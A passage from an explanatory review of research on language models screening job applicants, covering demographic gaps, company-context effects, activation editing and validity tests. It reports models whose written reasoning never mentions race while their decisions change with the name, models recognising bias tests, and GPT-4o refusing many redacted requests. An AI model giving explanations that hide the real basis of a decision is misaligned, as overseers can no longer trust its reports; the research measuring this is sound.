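Some of the interactions may instead come from the scoring scale and have little to do with the client. Gemini's scores ran from 3 to 9, and a candidate who is already near the bottom has little room to fall. Under a brief that requires on-site work, half the freelancers have already lost half a point for preferring remote work. Another weakness may lower their scores less for that reason alone, which would make penalties look heavier under remote briefs. A simple check is whether missing experience also lowers scores less for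 freelancers with no reputation, which would support this explanation.

### Names and degrees

On average, names made almost no difference to developers' scores. When the researchers looked for interactions, they found effects much smaller than suggested by their conclusion that Gemini applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups.

An Arabic man's name lowered an otherwise ideal candidate's score by 0.026 points. But Gemini penalised missing experience 0.071 points less for these candidates, so one with too little experience scored about 0.045 points higher than a comparable European man. One with no reputation scored about 0.094 points lower. The larger gap is only 7% of a standard deviation, so "fundamentally different" is too strong. Still, a gap that size could decide a near tie, which might matter over hundreds of thousands of searches.

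They also conclude that penalties are more severe for minority candidates with weaker signals, such as a partial skill match. For Arabic names, the results match this claim for reputation but show the opposite for skills and experience.

Women and Arabic men scored slightly lower when the project was remote. The researchers suggest that distance may amplify "taste-based biases", an economists' term for discrimination that comes from dislike rather than from beliefs about productivity. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes, and it isn't clear that the distinction applies to a language model.

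The near-zero average gap didn't hold for a second occupation. When the researchers repeated the experiment with writers of search-engine-friendly web content, a field where most of Malt's freelancers are women, Gemini scored female profiles significantly lower on average and Arabic ones slightly higher. Skills also had a much larger effect on scores. An employer who tested one job for bias would have learned little about the other, even with the same model and nearly the same prompt.

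The language may matter as well. All the prompts were in French, where a job title can reveal gender. Marie's profile used the female form, so both her first name and her job title indicated her gender. The researchers also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to help generate the dataset, so the model was scoring text it had partly written. Real freelancers' profiles are messier and might produce less regular weights.

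### Ranking three freelancers at a time

The researchers also had Gemini rank random groups of three profiles for the same brief. Skills became by far the most important attribute, while experience and reputation mattered much less than before, and names, education and past employers mattered more. Hoffmann and colleagues infer that a bias too small to notice in scores can grow when a model has to choose between people.

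That would matter to any employer who audits scores but hires from rankings. The evidence is thin, though, because the comparison uses each weight's share of the total, so when one share falls, the others must rise. Going by the largest effect for each attribute in the scoring version, halving the weights of experience and reputation would raise every other attribute's share by nearly half, even if the other weights stayed the same. To show that names counted for more, the researchers would need to report how often changing only a name changed the ranking.

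The paper also prints the same text for its ranking prompt as for its scoring prompt, which asks for one profile's score and doesn't mention ranking. This is presumably a copying error, but it means nobody can repeat the test exactly. The researchers call the analysis preliminary.

### Asking recruiters to rate invented profiles

A model's weights are easier to judge when compared with those of people who hire. But recruiters may not try very hard when rating invented applicants, or may give answers that make them look good. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, gave employers a reason to answer carefully and honestly. Employers know that the résumés are hypothetical, but the researchers use their ratings to match them with real job seekers, so careless or dishonest ratings get them worse matches.

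Hoffmann and colleagues proposed using this method to compare recruiters with Gemini. Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, have since used it with 348 recruiters on a large European freelance platform. The platform is Malt, according to the study's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), where economists register experiments. Each recruiter rated 25 invented profiles and then received recommendations for five real freelancers. Of the 60 recruiters who answered a follow-up survey, 96% said at least one recommendation was relevant.

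The recruiters hired for nine kinds of work and rated profiles for their own next project, and nearly all of them saw only freelancers with the skills they had asked for, so this isn't a matched test of Gemini. Some differences are still large enough to be interesting.

Experience affected recruiters' interest in hiring someone far less than it affected Gemini's scores. Four fewer years lowered recruiters' interest by about 0.06 standard deviations, while the drop from five years to one lowered Gemini's score by 1.7. Much of that gap may come from Gemini's brief, which listed five years as the client's minimum. Falling short of a stated minimum is worse than having somewhat less experience than another applicant. The recruiters' figure is also an average over a range of one to twenty years, so their penalty for beginners could be steeper.

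Gemini and the recruiters disagreed more clearly about daily rates. Gemini penalised freelancers who charged less than the client was offering, sometimes giving the justification that a low rate might indicate limited experience. Recruiters did rate more expensive freelancers as more competent, which gives some support to the idea that price signals quality. But they didn't penalise low rates. Their interest changed little across the lower half of the price range and fell sharply once a rate exceeded their budget. A client who relied on Gemini could miss good freelancers who undercharge.

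Deschamps and colleagues also asked recruiters separately how interested they were in a freelancer and how likely the freelancer was to accept an offer. Recruiters were no less interested in freelancers with Middle Eastern or North African names, but rated them slightly less likely to accept (by about 5% of a standard deviation, a weakly significant difference). Gemini was asked for a single "probability of hiring", which could combine the two. An employer who wants to know how suitable an applicant is should ask only about suitability.

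The recruiters' results can't confirm that large firms are stricter about experience. Ten more years of experience raised interest by 0.42 points among recruiters at organisations with more than ten employees and by 0.29 at smaller ones. This difference is in the same direction as Gemini's interaction, but its 95% interval runs from about −0.09 to +0.35. Only 66 recruiters worked at the larger organisations, and the experiment excluded the very largest firms, so few of their employers resembled the CAC 40 client in Gemini's brief. The comparison is also between different recruiters, whereas Gemini judged the same freelancers for both kinds of client.

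## When company descriptions change racial and gender gaps

A demographic gap is the difference in how often a model recommends equally qualified applicants from different groups for interview. It should be zero for every employer. People can reasonably disagree about how much a large firm should penalise missing experience, but it's harder to disagree about how to treat two résumés that are identical except for the name. A company profile that widens the gap therefore makes the model's decisions worse, even if it describes the company accurately.

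*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether details about the employer change racial and gender gaps. The researchers took up to 120 real IT résumés and gave each one names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, such as Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him). They then asked the model to answer yes or no on whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt also included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a long statement about equal opportunity.

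The simple prompt gave no details of the employer. The realistic one said that Meta was hiring for mid-level IT roles in San Francisco, Palo Alto and Seattle, then added a long passage about its culture from its careers website. The context effect here is the change in the demographic gap:

context effect = (Black rate − White rate, with company text) − (Black rate − White rate, without it)

With the simple prompt, Mistral Small 24B recommended 87.9% of Black candidates and 85.9% of White ones, averaged over the four instructions. With Meta's text, it recommended 45.5% and 33.9%. The context effect is

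(45.5 − 33.9) − (87.9 − 85.9) = 11.6 − 2.0 = 9.6 percentage points

The table gives the same averages for all seven models, most of which their developers have since replaced. A positive gap favours Black candidates.

| Model | Interview rate, simple (%) | Interview rate, Meta (%) | Race gap, simple | Race gap, Meta |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87 | 40 | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86 | 53 | −0.7 | 10.3 |
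| Gemma 3 27B | 93 | 83 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 95 | 80 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84 | 68 | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 49 | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 59 | 1.1 | 6.6 |

The gender gaps favoured women and were mostly smaller. GPT-4o's gap was already 3.8 points with the simple prompt, so the anti-bias instructions hadn't fully worked even before Meta's text raised it to 6.1.

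### Stricter models have more room for a gap

Every model also became stricter when it read about Meta. Strictness matters because a small preference can't change a decision about someone far above the cutoff. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had this problem when it tested nine open-weight models on 620 résumés, some of which hinted at an ethnic background through hobbies or community work. Most of the models shortlisted everyone, so their yes-or-no decisions couldn't have shown a gap.

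Perhaps Mistral always had the same small preference, and Meta's text only moved the cutoff to where more candidates were close to it. The z function from signal detection theory gives a rough check. Suppose Mistral gives every candidate a hidden score, the scores follow a normal curve, and it says yes above some cutoff. Black candidates' advantage, in standard deviations of the hidden score, is then

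simple prompt: z(0.879) − z(0.859) ≈ 0.09

with Meta's text: z(0.455) − z(0.339) ≈ 0.30

The stricter cutoff explains only a small part of the increase in the gap. If the advantage had stayed at 0.09 while the interview rate fell to 40%, the gap would have grown from 2 points to about 3.5, but it grew to 11.6.

The published error bars are probably too narrow. Karvonen and Marks pooled results from the four anti-bias instructions as if they were independent experiments, but all four used the same résumés. In the worst case, the error bars should be twice as wide. Mistral's gap would still be statistically significant, but Gemma 2's 2-point gap might not be.

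### Written reasoning and the top 10%

Karvonen and Marks also had three commercial models write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. In another version, they added a selectivity instruction, which said the job had attracted more than 200 applications for ten interview slots and only candidates in roughly the top 10% should get through. All the results below come from prompts that included Meta's text, and the interview rates are in brackets.

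| Model | Race gap, yes or no only | Race gap, with reasoning | Race gap, with reasoning and selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.4 (49%) | 0.1 (87%) | 7.4 (47%) |
| Claude | 8.9 (68%) | 2.4 (84%) | 7.8 (62%) |
| GPT-4o | 6.6 (59%) | 3.8 (80%) | 4.6 (20%) |

The researchers conclude that reasoning eliminated the racial gap and the selectivity instruction brought it back. That describes Gemini well, but GPT-4o's gap never went away, and it leaned towards Black candidates under all four anti-bias instructions. The researchers switched models partway through the Claude row because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the selectivity instruction. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its place, and their raw data list that older model for both reasoning columns.

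Reasoning also made the models more lenient, which by itself would shrink a gap. If Gemini's preference had stayed as strong as in its yes-or-no answers, an interview rate of 87% would still have left a gap of about 4 points. The actual gap was 0.1, so reasoning apparently reduced the preference. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts a gap of nearly 5 points, not much above the actual 3.8, so greater leniency may account for most of the improvement.

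The selectivity instruction barely changed GPT-4o's gap in percentage points, but it lowered the interview rate for White candidates from 95% to 79% of the rate for Black candidates. With the instruction, the rates were 17.7% and 22.3%. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the four-fifths rule, under which US regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's as initial evidence of adverse impact. The rule usually protects minority applicants, but the ratio can be calculated in either direction. An employer that interviews a small share of its applicants should therefore look at the ratio as well as the difference.

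Later results for written reasoning are less encouraging. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested seven models on the same collection of résumés and a mid-level IT job at Meta, and all seven reasoned before deciding. Five favoured women and five favoured candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash again showed no racial gap that met the researchers' criteria, though it favoured women by about 3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured Black-sounding names by 3.7 points; Karvonen and Marks hadn't tested it with reasoning and Meta's text alone. Because Meta was the only employer, these results can't show how much of each gap came from the company.

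Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Small Changes, Big Impact* that asking models to explain their answers may amplify bias. They made 4,100 résumés for the Singapore job market, removing names but leaving in languages and hobbies that hint at ethnicity and gender.

### Reasons that never mention race

Employers may not be able to detect a demographic gap by reading the model's reasons. In conditions where the gap was statistically significant, Karvonen and Marks searched the model's written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it. They found no mention of race or gender as a factor.

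The researchers then examined the longer reasoning that Anthropic trained Claude 4 Sonnet to produce before answering. For this test, they raised the number of interview slots in the instructions from 10 to 20. Claude recommended Black candidates and women 10 to 11 points more often than White candidates and men. Its decision reversed on 63 résumés when the name changed, and its reasoning didn't mention demographics in any of those cases either.

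In one case, Claude accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. The résumé described a long career in government and military IT. Claude called Williams's core skills transferable but treated Baker's identical background as a reason to doubt that he was among the top applicants. Either explanation would look reasonable to a recruiter who saw only that one.

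A single reversal could be chance, so the evidence of bias is the difference in interview rates across many résumés. Every prompt told the model not to consider race, which makes it less surprising that its explanations didn't mention race. But someone who read only the explanations would have missed the problem.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its reasoning, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Despite this greater openness, Grok favoured candidates with Black-sounding names by about 3 points in the hiring test.

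### What in the company text caused the gap

Meta's text included passages about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the models to favour Black candidates and women. Karvonen and Marks deleted everything from the section on accessibility and engagement onwards and retested the three commercial models, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Explicit diversity language therefore wasn't necessary to produce them. However, the prompt still named Meta, and the models may have learned from their training data how such a company hires.

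Descriptions of two other companies, Palantir and General Motors, produced gaps in the same direction. The Palantir prompt placed the job in Texas, but Palantir also asks in its description for people with a wide range of backgrounds, and General Motors asks staff to be inclusive. The three employers don't clearly differ in reputation or message, so other companies' descriptions might not produce gaps in the same direction.

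The company's name, the location and the culture text all changed together, and the prompt became much longer, so any of these could have contributed. Location could plausibly have affected strictness, since Claude's reasons for rejecting Baker included the lack of a stated location. The Meta prompt listed three cities and the General Motors prompt listed none. Mistral recommended about 65% of candidates for General Motors even with the selectivity instruction, compared with 40% for Meta without it. Its race gap for General Motors was 5.7 points, half the gap for Meta. There are no published results for General Motors' text without the selectivity instruction, so the two companies' effects can't be compared directly.

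The anti-bias instructions may have contributed too. With Meta's text, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points under an instruction explicitly forbidding the model to favour disadvantaged groups, and 14.9 under one telling it to question whether each missing requirement is necessary. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with a gap of 10.8 points under the first instruction and 5.4 under the second. The researchers report no results without any such instruction, so it's unclear whether the company text alone would have had the same effect.

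The realistic prompts also contained almost nothing about the job's duties or required skills. They described the company at length but the job only as a mid-level IT role. With so little information about the job, a model may rely more on the candidate's name. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this limitation. A full job description could shrink the gaps or introduce new ones, since Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that the wording of a posting can change them too.

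### Editing the model's internal activations

Because instructions hadn't worked reliably, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the four open-weight models. Each layer of a model represents every word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called an activation. An activation can be treated as a point in space, and a trait such as race often corresponds roughly to a direction in that space. They found the direction for each trait and moved every activation to the same position along it.

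For race, it works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on short invented scenarios, such as hiring and credit decisions, in which the person is identifiably Black or White. Average the activations for each group, giving r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its standard deviation so that highly variable ones don't dominate, and scale the result to length 1. This is the race direction, u.
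3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u). The dot product r·u measures how far r lies along u.
4. Whenever the model later reads a résumé, replace each activation v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Say the Black average lies at 3 along the race direction and the White average at 7, so the midpoint b is 5. An activation at 6.4 moves back by 1.4, and one at 3.2 moves forward by 1.8. Both end up at 5, so later steps can no longer use that direction to tell them apart. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers subtract a second term of the same form for gender.

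With Meta's text, the edit reduced the average race gap to below one point in all four models. Mistral's gap went from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 in favour of White ones. The edit worked about as well with General Motors' text and the selectivity instruction. This is impressive because the invented scenarios contained no real résumés or company profiles.

The edit also worked in a test without names, where the researchers signalled race through membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Before the edit, Mistral and Gemma 3 12B each favoured the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. The edit used a direction derived from other racial cues and removed most of the gap, which suggests that race was involved, although a college can also signal prestige. In Gemma 3 12B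 it overshot, leaving a gap of about 2 points in favour of the predominantly White colleges.

Karvonen and Marks measured the loss in general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Mistral's score fell by 0.1 percentage points, Gemma 2's by 0.5, the larger Gemma 3 model's by 1.1, and the smaller one's by 3.7. A cruder method, which sets the position along the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

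The larger cost for an employer may be a change in who gets an interview. These are the interview rates with Meta's text:

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9% | 45.5% | 33.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.3% | 58.6% | 66.9% | 67.1% |

The edit closed Mistral's gap by lowering the rate for Black candidates, but it raised Gemma 3 12B's rates for both groups above either group's original rate. Correcting a 10-point gap doesn't require raising everyone's chances, although the researchers attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. Exam scores don't measure whether the edited model still picks the better candidates. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so employers that use GPT, Claude or Gemini through their developers' services can't use it.

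### Finance and healthcare employers in Japan

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, looked for gender gaps in how models score Japanese résumés. They converted 60 American résumés into the standard Japanese format and made 24 versions of each, using 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B) scored the candidates from 1 to 10.

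Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on average. GPT-4o had the largest gap relative to the variation in its score differences, and Llama's gap wasn't statistically significant. The models also rated women slightly higher for fit with Japanese workplace culture. Women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan, so this result would be odd if the models were imitating Japanese employers.

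The study used a fictional finance company and a fictional healthcare company, and women's advantage was slightly larger in finance (a Cohen's d of 0.23, against 0.19 in healthcare). But each company had its own 30 résumés and its own jobs, so the difference could come from the applicants or the work, and it isn't a context effect in the sense used for Meta. The prompt also gave only the employer's name and industry, with no description of its culture, and the study had no version without an employer.

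The researchers kept the résumés fixed and varied the job, assessing each finance résumé for finance manager and secretary, and each healthcare résumé for doctor and nurse. Women's advantage was largest for secretary (0.26) and smallest for nurse (0.17), with the other two in between. If the models had simply matched women to stereotypically female jobs, the advantage for nurse should have been among the largest.

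An instruction to ignore name and gender changed the average gap only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which could be chance. Removing the name nearly eliminated the gap because it made the male and female versions identical. The scores of these identical prompts still differed 17% of the time, although the researchers had set the temperature to zero. GPT-4o also refused 42% of requests in which a privacy placeholder replaced the name.

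### Fourteen models and thousands of real vacancies

The models in these experiments mostly favour Black candidates and women, whereas field experiments with human employers have found that White applicants get more callbacks. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, argue that bias reversed direction between generations of language models. They gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented entry-level applicants for 6,006 real US vacancies. The applicants in each pair differed only in a name that signalled race, and the model answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone screen.

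GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.1 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for gender gaps favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

The later pattern is well supported, but the reversal depends on a single old model. In An and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 scored women higher than comparable men, so the direction of even that model's gap apparently changed with the materials or the version. Gao and colleagues suggest that newer training methods are moving models towards neutrality. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, fits this idea because it had no significant gap on race or gender, but GLM-5.1, released a month later, had the second-largest gap in favour of Black names, at 1.6 points.

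Each prompt named the real company, the job title and the location, but had no culture text, selectivity instruction or anti-bias instruction. Karvonen and Marks tested a preview version of one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its gap was 8.4 points with Meta's text but only 0.4 here, although it accepted a similar share of applicants (49% and 40%). A real company's name and a strict cutoff evidently aren't enough to produce a large gap. The larger gap could be due to the culture text, the anti-bias instruction or the combination, or to the different résumés and jobs.

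Gao and colleagues had many employers in their data but didn't report the gap for each one. Their applicants, job titles and locations also changed from vacancy to vacancy, so a breakdown by company would mix the effects of these differences with the effect of the employer. Each company's estimate would also be noisy. If the vacancies were spread evenly over the 108 companies in the field experiment they followed, each company would have about 222 pairs. GPT-4o mini's answers differed within about 4% of pairs, so one company's gap would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, twice the model's average gap. Sending the same applicants to every company would remove the differences between applicants and make a much smaller context effect detectable.

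## Tests in which the better candidate is known

A demographic gap in scores should be zero, but most context effects have no obvious correct size. Varshney and Ganuthula couldn't tell whether the startup profile had made GPT's scores more or less accurate, because nobody knew what the applicants should have scored.

### Where a right answer can come from

The best standard would be how well people do in the job, but an employer learns that only about the applicants it hires. Recruiters can rate every applicant, but two recruiters often disagree about the same résumé. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) takes its correct answers from a public dataset that labels each pairing of a résumé and a job as a fit or not. *AutoScreen-FW* had no recruiters' judgments for its résumés, so it treats the judgments of several OpenAI models as correct, one model at a time. The same screening decision can therefore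 count as right or wrong depending on which model is used as the standard.

Another approach is to construct the applicants so that the correct answer is known in advance. This idea comes from software engineering, where testers often don't know a program's correct output but do know how a change in the input should affect it. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) applied the idea in *Beyond Accuracy* to language software, such as programs that rate how positive a tweet is. Their invariance tests make a change that shouldn't matter, such as replacing one city with another in a message to an airline. Their directional tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame" to the message shouldn't make the rating more positive.

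Equivalent tests for hiring could check that deleting a required skill from a résumé doesn't raise its score, and that turning its bullet points into paragraphs doesn't change who ranks first.

### Résumé pairs with a known order

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (February 2026), Castleman, Shen and colleagues built pairs of this kind from 186 real job descriptions covering 25 job titles. A language model extracted each job's required and preferred qualifications, then wrote a base résumé with all the required qualifications and no others. It removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker applicant, and added one, two or three preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. For equal pairs, it reworded the base résumé without changing the qualifications, and the researchers gave the two copies different signals of race and gender.

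The known order depends on two axioms. Write R(a) for the set of applicant a's qualifications that are relevant to the job.

1. Strict preference: if R(a) contains everything in R(b) and something more, a valid screener prefers a.
2. Indifference: if R(a) = R(b), a valid screener treats a and b as equals.

Neither axiom covers two applicants who each have something relevant that the other lacks, such as Morgan, who has eight years at a large company, and Ellis, who has broad experience at tiny ones. Such pairs are common on real shortlists, so passing these tests is only a minimum that any screener should meet.

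The models could pick the first applicant, pick the second or decline to choose. Castleman and colleagues calculate two measures from the answers:

criterion validity = unequal pairs where the model picks the better applicant ÷ all unequal pairs

discriminant validity = equal pairs where the model declines to choose ÷ all equal pairs

Neither number means much alone. A model that always declined to choose would have a discriminant validity of 1 and a criterion validity of 0. One that always picked a candidate at random would have a discriminant validity of 0 and a criterion validity of about 0.5. Both terms are narrower here than in psychology, where criterion validity usually means how well a test predicts an outcome such as later job performance, which these pairs can't show because none of the candidates starts the job.

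### One pair in detail

One published pair of résumés is for a product manager who adapts software for other countries. The base résumé, under the name Ashanti Mack, shows three years of this work at Google and a degree in business administration. The stronger version, under the name Domonique Booker, is meant to add two preferred qualifications, a degree in a related field such as computer science and experience with automation and AI tools. Booker's degree is in computer science, and one bullet point now describes introducing AI tools with translation vendors and cutting turnaround times by 15%.

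By the first axiom, Booker should win. But that bullet point replaced one about Mack's work overseeing vendors, service agreements and project budgets. The model that wrote the résumés was instructed to keep the length and number of bullet points about the same, so a new qualification can replace evidence of an old one. Booker's summary still mentions expertise in vendor management, and most recruiters would probably prefer Booker, but Booker's résumé doesn't include everything in Mack's.

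Other pairs are more doubtful. One posting asked for a technical degree "or equivalent practical experience". The stronger applicant had a computer science degree from Harvard, and the weaker one listed no education. Seven of eight models declined to choose, which counts as an error. But if both résumés showed the same practical experience, both applicants met the requirement and the models were right not to choose. In another pair, the stronger applicant's summary claimed "technical curiosity and passion". Six of nine models declined to choose, but a recruiter could reasonably give that claim no weight.

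### Results by model

Castleman and colleagues tested nine models, all since superseded. The first two columns of figures average the results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini. The last two show how often each model declined to choose between equally qualified candidates.

| Model | Picked the better applicant, one qualification apart | Picked the better applicant, three apart | Declined, equal software engineers | Declined, equal nurse practitioners |
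|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 99% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 97% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 98% | 37% | 61% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 77% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55% | 92% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 82% | 96% | 99% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest criterion validity, 0.96 across all the unequal pairs. Llama 3.3 70B looks excellent on equal pairs, but it also declined to choose in about half of the pairs where one applicant was better by a single qualification, so both measures are necessary.

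When models failed on unequal pairs, they mostly declined to choose. The median model picked the weaker applicant in only 7% of its failures. Claude failed on about 4% of pairs and picked the weaker applicant in 7% of those, or roughly three pairs in a thousand. Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker one in about 18%. So the better models rarely rank the weaker applicant higher, but they often miss small differences, and the employer then needs a sensible way to break the tie.

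The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four (5%) for minor errors. If the unchecked pairs contain errors at a similar rate, those errors could account for a good part of Claude's 4% failure rate. The pairs are also tidier than real applications. When the researchers built pairs for software engineers from real résumés posted on Reddit, criterion validity fell by 0.09 on average, and from 0.72 to 0.43 for Llama 3.3 70B.

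The wording of the instructions mattered more than the researchers suggest. They describe results as similar across three versions of the prompt, which is fair for the averages, but individual models changed a lot. When a person rephrased the instructions without changing their meaning, Gemma 3 12B's criterion validity for software engineers fell from 0.96 to 0.69, while its discriminant validity rose from 0.37 to 0.89, because the model became much more likely to decline. A rewording by a language model cut Claude's discriminant validity from 0.95 to 0.72. Since rephrasing alone can change results this much, adding a company profile could too, even if the model uses none of the information in it.

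Results on equal pairs also varied with the job. GPT-5 declined to choose almost every time for software engineers but only about two-thirds of the time for wind turbine technicians. Castleman and colleagues also report that, when models could decline, they picked White software engineers more often than Black ones, the reverse of the pattern when they had to choose. That finding probably comes from a copying error, because the published software-engineer figures for race are identical to those for gender in every row, for all nine models. One table uses "W" for White and the other uses it for woman.

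Newer models do better at the simplest version of this task. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked four applications with ties allowed. When the applications differed only in the name or in a detail such as a hobby, the models tied them every time. But the rest of the text was identical, which made it easier to see that the candidates were equally qualified than it would be with reworded résumés. When later asked what the requests had been for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The ties are therefore weak evidence of how the models treat ordinary applications, where equally qualified people write different résumés.

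### The same qualifications, presented differently

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations* (September 2026), Qiangju Chen and Yang Xiao tested whether a model's choice between two applicants changes when their résumés are written differently. They took 17 occupations from O*NET, the US government's database of jobs, and invented six applicants for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. They produced five versions of each applicant's résumé: the original in bullet points, one with padding added, one in paragraphs, one polished as an AI writing tool would polish it, and one imitating the garbled text that software extracts from a badly laid-out file.

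Six small open-weight models scored every résumé separately, and the higher score in each pair won. Validity is the share of unequal pairs in which the stronger applicant scored higher, so it resembles Castleman and colleagues' criterion validity. The flip rate measures stability:

flip rate = decisions that differ from the decision on the original résumés ÷ all decisions compared

A decision can be a win for either applicant or a tie. Chen and Xiao call every change in the decision a reversal, but some changes are only between a tie and a win. In about a fifth of the base pairs, both applicants came from the same tier, so a tie may be the right answer.

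| Model | Validity | Flip rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with chat template | 0.781 | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.644 | 41.4% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.611 | 31.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, with chat template | 0.576 | 45.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.555 | 37.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with chat template | 0.551 | 28.5% |

The chat template is the set of markers placed around a user's message to match the format used in a chat model's training. Without it, Llama 3.1's validity was only 0.622 and its flip rate was 35.7%, so an employer running an open-weight model can lose a lot of accuracy through a small formatting mistake. For Gemma, the template doubled validity from 0.287 to 0.576 but made the results less stable, raising the flip rate from 36.3% to 45.6%.

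Llama could be right 78% of the time and still change nearly a third of its decisions because a model can make different errors each time. Suppose a model judges ten pairs from bullet-point résumés and gets pairs 1 and 2 wrong. It then judges the same ten from paragraphs and gets pairs 3 and 4 wrong. Its validity is 80% both times, but four of the ten decisions have flipped, two correcting an error and two introducing one.

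More generally, if a model is right with probability v and its errors on the two versions are unrelated, the expected flip rate is

2 × v × (1 − v)

For Llama's 0.781 this gives 34%, and for Mistral's 0.644 it gives 46%. The actual rates of 29.6% and 41.4% are only slightly lower. The comparison is rough because of the ties and the same-tier pairs, but it suggests that most of these models' errors depend on how the résumé is written. If a model made the same errors every time, its flip rate would be near zero. If that's right, averaging an applicant's scores over several rewritten versions of the résumé should improve accuracy, though Chen and Xiao didn't try it.

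A stable score is useful only if it is also valid. BM25, an old keyword-matching formula, had a flip rate of only 4%, but it ranked the stronger applicant higher in just 49% of pairs. It was stable largely because the rewritten résumés kept the same key phrases.

Chen and Xiao don't report how often a decision changed when the model scored the identical résumés again, so some of the flips could be random variation. The models they tested are very small by current standards, and larger ones may change their decisions less often. For Qwen, the only model with a published breakdown, the messy file extraction caused the most flips (47%) and padding the fewest (25%).

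### Scores compared with pass or fail

Roy and colleagues (November 2026) used Castleman and colleagues' method to compare ways of asking for a judgment. They started with one base résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, then removed or added up to three chosen qualifications in every combination, which gave 15 versions per job and 210 résumés in all. Four open-weight models judged each version 20 times.

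The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the average judgment moved in the expected direction compared with the base résumé. For pass-or-fail answers, the average is the share of the 20 runs in which the model shortlisted the applicant.

| Model | One requirement removed: pass/fail | One requirement removed: score | Three preferred qualifications added: pass/fail | Three preferred qualifications added: score |
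|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 11 | 4 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Scores did better than shortlisting decisions because a score can change without the applicant crossing a cutoff. MiniMax gave the base résumé for a backend software engineer an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 with three preferred ones added, but MiniMax shortlisted all three versions every time.

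The comparison is somewhat unfair to pass-or-fail answers, though. A base résumé that meets every requirement should already pass, so adding preferred qualifications should not change the answer. A model does fail if it still shortlists people who lack a requirement, as MiniMax did. The comparison also counts a score change of any size in the expected direction. If an edit had no effect, random variation would still move the average score in that direction for about half the jobs, so Nemotron's 9 out of 14 could easily be chance. *Beyond the Resumé* (2026), which tests an automated interviewer in a similar way, counts only changes of at least 4 percentage points in the model's stated probabilities.

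Another of the six formats was a checklist of whether the résumé contained evidence of each qualification. All four models reliably detected added evidence, but when evidence was removed, MiniMax correctly flagged its absence in only 26% of cases, compared with 87% for DeepSeek. An employer using MiniMax's checklist would therefore often see a tick beside a qualification that wasn't in the résumé, even though a checklist looks more transparent than a single score.

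### The order of the résumés

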